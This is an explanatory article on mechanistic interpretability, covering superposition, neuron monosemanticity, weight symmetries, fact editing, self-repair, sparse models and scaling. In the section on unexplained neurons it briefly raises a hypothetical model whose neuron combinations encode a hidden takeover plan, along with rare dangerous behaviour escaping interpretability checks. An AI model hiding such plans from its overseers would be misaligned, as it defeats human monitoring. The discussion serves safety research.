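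Autoencoders with the penalty on active entries agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement using smaller dictionaries of that kind. Agreement also rose with longer training, but fell as dictionaries grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the same problem, and its subtitle states that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

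Biologists have a much easier time here, because cell types largely match even between two different flies. But both autoencoder training runs used the same network, so the disagreement comes from the autoencoders. The network may have no single correct set of features, or autoencoders may just be a poor tool for finding them.

### Brains overlap their codes too

Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition is closely related to the distributed codes neuroscientists have long studied, in which many cells together represent one thing. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes sparsity, where only a small fraction of neurons are active at any time, as a link between brains and AI. Sparse autoencoders also draw heavily on neuroscience. In the 1990s, researchers trained a program to rebuild natural photographs from a few active entries,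 and it learned edge detectors much like those of cells in the visual cortex.

Many nerve cells are also about as hard to label as a polysemantic neuron. Neuroscientists say a cell has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of things, such as a particular picture during a particular task. Such cells are common in the prefrontal cortex and can be useful to the animal.

Suppose an animal should press a lever if a light is red or a tone is high, but not both. A cell that adds inputs from a "red" cell and a "high" cell and fires above a threshold cannot implement this rule, because if either input alone makes it fire, both together will too. Adding a third input cell that fires only when the light is red and the tone is high solves the problem, because it can inhibit the response. This mixed selectivity gives the brain extra dimensions for representing combinations, whereas superposition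 represents many features in few dimensions, but the two can look alike in recordings of a single cell.

It is not clear whether artificial networks or brains overlap their codes more. Mineault and colleagues thought that networks did, but they had not measured it. Research methods also bias the comparison. Someone who records a nerve cell for an hour while showing an animal a few dozen stimuli may never show the one that would reveal a second response. Researchers can check a network's neurons on billions of tokens, so those neurons may look messier partly because researchers have examined them more thoroughly.

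### The case that networks are already clean

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study neurons directly, without first untangling them with an autoencoder. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It starts with the two examples from image networks that did most to persuade people of superposition.

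The more famous one is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had looked at its images hundreds of times before he asked what single thing it might be detecting, and he now thinks it is a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. With enough imagination one can find something in common between almost any two things, so a description is more convincing if it also picks out new images. Cammarata clarified in a revision on 30 October that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

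The other example was a circuit Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says nothing in the later layers reads that combination, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of this form.

His alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things, but each step was small. Under superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one of them does not help predict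 the others.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he says that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things. The larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

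This is a real challenge to the toy experiments. When those networks ran out of room, they could only drop features or overlap them, because no artificial feature resembled another. Real cars resemble one another, so a real network can group them into a broader category instead. But one image network, even at many sizes, can't show that language models never use superposition. The evidence also depends on Cammarata's judgment of whether his own examples make sense.

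### Counting neurons with one job

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

The word "pole" comes from the way neurons work in many recent models. Each one multiplies two numbers:

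activation = SiLU(g · stream) × (u · stream)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The poles are the two extremes of the product, strongly positive and strongly negative. At one pole, the neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, and at the other it subtracts the same list. It makes sense to count the poles separately, since they have opposite effects on later layers. But a neuron with unrelated functions at its two poles then counts as two units with one function each, where an older study might have classified it as polysemantic.

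Earlier results were much lower than 90%. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got zero because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in his newsletter, thezvi, that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Among other differences, they are for different models.

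Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks that about 70% of the neurons he sampled have one main meaning. He sampled 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons at random, which gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the rise from 1.7%.

The two figures measure different things, though. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron and tested how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variation for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail this test because GPT-4 had described it badly, or because its weak activations followed some other pattern. The 2026 figure is based on judgements of whether each neuron has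 one main meaning. Some of the increase comes from better tools and some from an easier test, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without applying one test to both sets of results.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where he draws the line. Weak activations tend to make a neuron's meaning broader. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. But tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. Many of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Another neuron responded to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too.

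*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains why these arguments are hard to settle. Researchers say a unit has a single meaning when it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or cannot be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the "do it yourself" neuron may have a single history and a short description, but it could still be split into smaller parts.

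### The companion paper and other tests

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more systematic study on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its MLP neurons into groups and uses only some groups for each token.

They first disabled the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations on every run. The model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions, so the team concentrated on those.

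Next they traced what made each neuron fire and how later parts of the model used its output, and they grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the rest. A neuron that responds to very different texts can still have one mode if it does the same thing in all of them. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

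Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron from experiments, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, another model used the description to distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else, so a description as broad as "legal writing" would do well for a neuron that responds only to court citations.

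In the second, stricter test, the researchers disabled a neuron, had a model use the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and put the predictions in place of the real values. This undid 73% of the damage they judged reversible. In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result would be hard to get from a description invented just to fit a list of examples.

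High scores like these would mean less if any direction in activation space could achieve them. A skilled agent might find a plausible explanation even for a random mixture of neurons. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as a baseline. The case for neurons as the right units depends more on how far they outscore this baseline than on their absolute scores.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability being tractable, but researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, so adding a sparse autoencoder may not make circuits any simpler.

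*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in response to both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and a question about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. The neuron would look clearly polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire.

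Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against the idea that neurons store unrelated things together. A neuron has only one list of numbers to add or subtract, so if it served two unrelated purposes at the same pole, it would write something for both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

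Neurons have done reasonably well in practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

### What clean neurons would leave unexplained

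Even if every neuron had only one meaning, superposition could still occur in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and all of them write to a stream of only 1,600 numbers per token. Unless most neurons write the same things as one another, their directions must overlap. A researcher with full access to the weights can read each neuron's direction from them without training a dictionary. But attention heads also write to the stream, and later layers may read out combinations that no single neuron wrote. Features therefore look easier to separate than they did in 2023, but only for a researcher who starts from the neurons rather than the stream.

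Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the essay interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A description of either neuron alone would not reveal this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them one by one, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons.

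Tigges and colleagues' results don't remove this worry. A 2.9% rise in loss is small, but loss is an average over ordinary text, so something a model does on one token in a million barely affects it. That rare behavior might depend on the weak activations the team disabled. The tornado mode shows that rare second functions exist, though this one seems harmless.

Cammarata expects neurons to get easier to understand as more of the network is explained, because explaining each neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. If he is right, a researcher who understood nearly all the neurons could notice when some of them combined in a way that made no sense. This is plausible, but testing it would require an account of a whole model.

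Biologists don't usually have to meet Nanda's standard. A physiologist who knew the main job of 90% of the cell types in an organ, and could predict when they would be active, would understand the organ very well by the field's standards. People who want to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour in a model also need to know about the other 10%, the weak activations and the combinations. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from this stricter standard, and would remain even if a network's neurons were as easy to label as cells.

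## No fixed anatomy: where a function sits in a network

Neuroscientists looking for the part of a brain that does a particular job can usually start from anatomy. The substantia nigra, for example, is a pair of dark bands in the midbrain. It sits in nearly the same place in every healthy person, and other mammals have a counterpart. Many of its cells make dopamine, a chemical messenger. They need a particular enzyme to do this, so a researcher can find the same type of cell in another animal by staining tissue for that enzyme.

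Doctors learned what these cells do largely by seeing what happens when they are damaged. People with Parkinson's disease, who move slowly and stiffly, have lost many of them. In 1982 several young drug users in California developed similar symptoms soon after injecting a contaminated synthetic opioid. The contaminant, MPTP, kills these cells, and it caused the same symptoms in monkeys when researchers gave it to them. Because the region is always in the same place, doctors could also use each finding to know where to look in the next patient.

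A cell's neighbours are also a clue to its function. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and long ones delay signals, so cells that work together tend to be close to one another in the brain.

In a neural network, a unit's position and neighbours say almost nothing about what it does, and damage is hard to interpret.

### Why position carries no information

Suppose neuron 7 of an MLP layer detects French and neuron 9 detects Python code. A researcher can swap their positions by exchanging rows 7 and 9 of W_in, the matching entries of b_in, and columns 7 and 9 of W_out. Each detector keeps its weights and bias. The layer's output stays the same because the layer adds up the contributions of all its neurons, and the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

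Any other reordering works too, so a layer of 4,096 neurons has 4096! equivalent arrangements (4096 × 4095 × … × 1), or about 10^13,020. *Model Merging* (2026) calculates the total for a whole network by multiplying the counts for its layers. For 32 such layers, that product has more than 400,000 digits.

This isn't a problem for someone studying a single network, because neuron 7 stays where it is. But the random starting weights largely determine which neuron ends up detecting French, so knowing that neuron 7 does so in one network doesn't help find the French neuron in a network trained from different starting weights.

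The entries of the residual stream have even less of a fixed identity, because a researcher can mix them as well as reorder them. Suppose a stream has only two entries, (5, 0), and a neuron reads it with the weights (1, 0). The neuron receives 5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 5. If the researcher rotates both lists by the same angle, the stream can become (3, 4) and the weights (0.6, 0.8). The neuron still receives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The information that was all in the first entry is now spread across both, but the model behaves exactly as before.

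In a real model the rotation is a large matrix Q, and the changes are:

stream → Q · stream

W_in → W_in · Qᵀ

W_out → Q · W_out

Qᵀ undoes Q, so the nonlinearity receives the same numbers as before, and the new W_out writes its results into the rotated stream. *ARO* (2026) explains that the same Q has to go into the token embeddings, every layer and the final step that produces the predictions. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports a numerical check in which the rotation cancelled to within about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Rotating the stream without adjusting the weights changed what the model computed.

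Whether a rotation is harmless also depends on the rescaling step between layers. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its overall size, and rotation leaves that size unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so not every rotation is harmless with LayerNorm.

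Engineers use the symmetry. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to remove outliers, a few unusually large activations that make a model hard to compress. These outliers would not exist if training treated all directions alike. A likely cause is the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It usually sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately, which slightly favours the existing axes. This slight preference is weak evidence about what any entry means.

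The nonlinearity rules out this kind of mixing for MLP neurons, but their order within a layer is still arbitrary. Every neuron in a layer reads from and writes to the whole stream, so neuron 1 is no closer to neuron 2 than to neuron 4,096, and a long connection takes no more resources than a short one.

### Finding a fact and changing it

A function could still have a definite place within one network, and a researcher with full access to the weights could find it by experiment. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps to change that fact. The study used GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model knew.

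To locate a fact, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a 92.3% probability as the Space Needle's location. When they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.1%. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. If most of it returns, those layers appear to carry the fact.

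Next they edited the model to give a false answer. Their main method, ROME, changes the output weights of a single MLP layer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest rise possible:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Edits to a fact were generally no more successful at the layers where tracing had located it, although they should be if the fact sits in those layers. The editing method ROME had an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, edits did slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

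When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation in success for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the same stream, so an edit in one layer may override what the others have added. The paper calls this surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers around usually ruins the model. Tracing is still useful, according to the paper, because it helped show that the last token of the subject's name matters for recalling a fact. Tracing locates the information during a run,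 which turns out to be different from finding the best place to intervene.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones, then picked the 16 heads whose probes did best. Adding a "truthful" direction to the output of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads.

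But the direction they added was the average difference between true and false answers, which may have suited the chosen heads better than the random ones. So they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit worked about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. At 16 random heads, it often worked just as well. When they then tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough alone, and none of those five had a high probe score.

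This result counts against the common practice of confirming an interpretability finding by changing a component and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. Every head writes to the stream, so a good enough edit can probably insert the same correction from many places. The 16 chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be connected to information stored in the model, even if they have no special control over the text it generates.

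Other work suggests that location does matter if researchers look for the right components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from later ones that extract it for the answer. Tracing methods tend to select the later components because those affect the output most directly, but the paper argues that edits to the lookup components are more robust. An edit can succeed on the original question and still leave the fact available through another route, and a rewrite score for that question would not detect the remaining route.

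*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared targeted edits to located components with ordinary fine-tuning of all layers. Both were meant to correct failures of language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In the Qwen model, the targeted edit outperformed fine-tuning in all three training runs without loss of general ability. It failed in the other model families tested. Gemma and Nemo collapsed, OLMo-3 lost earlier abilities, and the results for Phi-4 were unstable. Localization can therefore help, but success in one model family did not predict success in the others.

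### Later layers compensate

The neurotoxin MPTP showed what the substantia nigra does by destroying part of it. But removing an important component from a language model can make that component look unimportant, because later layers make up for the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a model with seven billion weights. They calculated how much an attention layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top-ranked next token, then replaced that output with the layer's output on an unrelated prompt. For most layers, the score fell by less than the direct contribution, although one might expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also lose an input they rely on.

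They found two causes. When they disabled attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less when its lead was smaller. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Some researchers had blamed such behaviour on dropout.

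Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they disabled single attention heads in models of several families. They define it as

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

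Possibly 30% of the effect comes from the rescaling step. The output of a head that supports the right answer often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The rescaling step then divides by a smaller number, which increases everything that remains, even if no backup component takes over.

Brains compensate for damage too, and people with early Parkinson's disease may lose many dopamine cells before they notice any symptoms. But an animal often needs days or weeks to recover a function, whereas a network compensates within the same run, with no change to its weights. Experimenters therefore cannot avoid the effect by measuring quickly, which makes simple lesion experiments unreliable. With full access to the weights, they can often work around this by disabling a head while holding all later components at their original values, which nobody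 can do in a brain, and measuring only the head's direct contribution.

### The anatomy networks do have

The order of the layers is fixed, and a layer can use only the output of earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling early layers did a lot of damage even though those layers contributed almost nothing directly to the final score. The last layers had only direct effects, because few layers remained to use their output. The fixed order gives a network a coarse kind of anatomy, a little like the eye coming before the visual cortex.

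Some attention heads also have recognizable jobs. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in the text when the model has to predict who received something. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines two other heads that lower the score of a token the model is about to repeat. When researchers disabled three name movers, these two heads had less to suppress, which explained 39% of the self-repair, meaning the rest of the network's compensation for the disabled heads. A researcher can look for heads with the same jobs in another model, but their index numbers won't help locate them, because heads within a layer can trade places just as neurons can.

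Some models split their MLP neurons into groups called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which groups process each token. Researchers can use these choices to identify which neurons could have taken part in a given step. However, the router doesn't have to divide the work into subjects that a person would recognize, such as law or chemistry.

Related features, such as two landmarks in the same city, tend to have more similar directions than unrelated ones. Rotating the stream preserves this similarity because it leaves all angles unchanged. A researcher who has found one feature can therefore search nearby directions for related ones. These groups of similar directions are the closest thing a network has to neighbouring cells, but they exist in the space of activations, not in the arrangement of the units.

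Functional localization, one of the neuroscience methods that He and colleagues recommend to interpretability researchers, can also find functional groups in networks. To find the language regions of someone's brain, neuroscientists scan the person reading sentences and then strings of made-up words, and select the places that respond more to the sentences. Researchers have run the same comparison on the units of language models. Disabling a small set of the most selective units harmed the models' language much more than disabling the same number of random ones.

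Random units therefore fail as substitutes here, unlike the random heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment. The two tests measure different things, since it may be possible to steer a behaviour from many places even when it normally depends on only a few. Neuroscientists need the localizer because the exact borders of language regions vary from person to person, but they know roughly where to look. In a network, the selected units have no expected location, so a researcher has to run the test on every new model.

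### How modular brains really are

Some people who have studied the brain think its modularity makes it easier to interpret than a neural network, despite its messy cells. Regions such as the substantia nigra have particular jobs, and an adult brain can rearrange itself only to a limited extent. Suppose someone tried to hide their fear from a neuroscientist who had electrodes in their brain. With practice they might feel less afraid, but they probably couldn't move the same fear to a different part of the brain. A neural network has no such limit, and further training can move a representation or spread it over different components.

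However, the substantia nigra is ancient, and many animals that have something like it are not very intelligent. Animals that seem more intelligent tend to have more tissue like the cerebral cortex, which is less differentiated and can take on many functions. If flexible intelligence depends on such tissue, the part of the brain most comparable to a language model is also the part where anatomy helps researchers least. There may also be a limit to how modular engineers can make a network without making it less capable.

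Defenders of modularity answer that cortex is less flexible than this suggests. Most long connections form before birth, and later learning mostly changes local connections. This is why everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head. After a stroke, much of the recovery comes from tissue close to the damage, not from a distant region taking over the whole function.

Fixed wiring does not guarantee fixed functions, however. A transformer's wiring is fixed, and training changes only the strengths of its connections, yet the same design can learn French or chess. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex is in its usual place but often responds to touch or speech. Neuroscientists can therefore rely on anatomy to locate the large regions of cortex, but it helps them much less with the computations inside those regions. Interpretability researchers have no comparable map of a network's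 large regions, apart from the order of the layers.

Changes to a network can also be more orderly than the fear example implies. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the hidden units of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights still correspond to one another. A map of the original model is therefore a reasonable starting point for studying the fine-tuned models, though a researcher still has to check whether each unit does the same job.

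### Building anatomy in

Developers could also train networks to have more anatomy. In a topographic language model, each unit has a position on an imaginary sheet, and training penalises neighbouring units for responding differently. Units with similar functions then form patches, as they do in parts of the cortex. Brain development also determines where patches form, but this penalty doesn't, so a second training run could put a patch somewhere else on the sheet.

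Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried limiting the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Most models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and all were trained on Python code.

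To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on that circuit.

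The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, so it can be described in full. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

A second circuit computes how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors. When they tested the model on long nested lists, it did close them wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a failure from the mechanism is a strong result, although the task is very simple.

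Sparse weights also remove the freedom to rotate the stream. A typical rotation mixes the stream's entries and would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so individual entries in a sparse model can have meanings of their own. Reordering neurons only moves the zeros around, so the quotation-mark neuron could still be at any position in the next model. Researchers can trace the connections within a sparse model, but they still have to locate that neuron again in each new one.

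A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But Gao and colleagues found that their more complex circuits still spread some concepts over several units that also had other functions.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect sparse models to reach the frontier, and hope at best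 for a series of them up to the level of GPT-3.

Gao and colleagues have also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", simple networks that translate the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different coding task worked less well. Both models in the quotation-mark test had only four layers. For a frontier model, they suggest building a sparse model that covers only a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because a sparse counterpart of the whole model would take too much computing power.

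## Size: do models grow faster than the tools?

Cost keeps sparse models away from the frontier, and it also limits the tools for studying ordinary models. From 2018 to 2023, the leading models grew roughly as fast as people usually fear, becoming ten times larger by the time a tool worked on models of one size. Since then, the leading models have grown much more slowly, while researchers have extended their tools to much larger models.

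### How large the leading models are

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year after that (Romero, 2023, *Size Doesn't Matter*). GPT-3 was therefore 1,500 times the size of the first model, released two years earlier. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4, released in March 2023, but a common estimate is 1.8 trillion.

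Models then got smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimates that GPT-4o had about 200 billion weights and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He inferred this from speed and price, since smaller models generate text faster and more cheaply. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. Erdil warns that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. But the trend doesn't depend on guesses about closed models, because the best open-weight models of the time had only 70 and 123 billion weights and outscored the original GPT-4 on a broad set of benchmarks.

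Erdil gives several reasons for the change. After ChatGPT became popular, companies spent far more on running their models, so it made sense to train a smaller model for longer. They also trained small models to imitate large ones. According to new research on scaling, the same training budget was better spent on more data and fewer weights. Fast generation also became more valuable with models that reason at length before answering.

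He expected growth to resume, with an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. Developers of closed models rarely publish sizes, so this is hard to check. Among open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion weights, and Cammarata describes Kimi K3, from 2026, as having trillions. The analyst firm Omdia estimates that frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026). A growth rate for models of undisclosed size is somewhat doubtful, but this one agrees in direction with Erdil's estimates.

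These figures count all of a model's weights, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token, according to Dataku, an anonymous blog that compiles published figures and industry estimates. Google's PaLM, from 2022, used all 540 billion of its weights for every token, whereas the blog puts the best models of 2025 at 17 to 37 billion active weights. Explaining how a model chose one token means dealing with the active weights, while knowing everything it might do means dealing with all of them.

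Neither number measures all of the growth. Llama 3 70B is the same size as Llama 2 70B but had much more training, so its weights may hold more that needs explaining. Reasoning models also use more computation per answer. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, a researcher has about eleven times as many steps to account for, even if the model is no larger.

### How large a model researchers have covered

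The table compares a large model from each year with some of the larger models that researchers had studied by then.

| Year | A leading model and its total weights | Studies of large models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion (estimate) | Labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion); probes on a model with 6.9 billion |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 9B; large dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of GPT-4 |
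| 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, about 1 trillion | Dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3 27B; circuit tracing on selected prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 2026 | Kimi K3, trillions | A dictionary for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking; neuron descriptions for a Qwen model with 35 billion |

On size alone, the tools caught up considerably with the models between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, OpenAI tried to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, when GPT-4 was about 1,200 times as large. In 2025, Gemma 3 27B had dictionaries throughout the network, and Kimi K2 Thinking was about 37 times as large. GPT-4 was about 67 times as large as Gemma 3 27B, so the ratio fell even with GPT-4 as the standard.

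However, the table records only that a tool exists for a model, not how well it works. For example, most of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL were poor. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that by 2024 and 2025, strategies that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real language models, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text.

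Dictionaries also cover less of the largest models than of smaller ones. OpenAI's 2024 dictionary for GPT-4 was very large for its time, with 16 million entries, but it covered only one layer. A dictionary for one layer can show what the model represents there, but researchers need dictionaries for the other layers to trace how the model computes those representations.

### What a dictionary costs

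The encoder and the decoder of a sparse autoencoder each need one weight for every pairing of a number in the activations with an entry in the dictionary. For activations of length d and a dictionary of m entries, this comes to

weights ≈ 2 × d × m

If d is 8,192 and m is one million, the autoencoder has about 16 billion weights. For a model with 60 layers, one autoencoder per layer takes about a trillion weights in total.

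The model itself is much smaller. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, or 0.8 billion for this d, so 60 layers have about 48 billion. The dictionaries therefore have about 20 times as many weights as the model they describe. In general the ratio is

2dm / 12d² = m / 6d

As models grow, the computation a feature dictionary needs stays the same relative to the model's own if the number of entries grows in proportion to the model's width d. This ratio rises only if wider models need disproportionately more entries, and nobody knows whether they do. When Anthropic published its dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, its researchers said they had no estimate of how many features the model had. Finding all of them might take more computation than training the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024).

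A full set of fixed-size dictionaries has 20 times as many weights as the 48-billion-weight model, but training it takes much less compute because dictionaries need far fewer tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens. If the model learned from 15 trillion tokens and each dictionary from 8 billion, each dictionary would see about one token for every 1,900 the model saw, and training the full set would take about 1% of the compute used to train the model.

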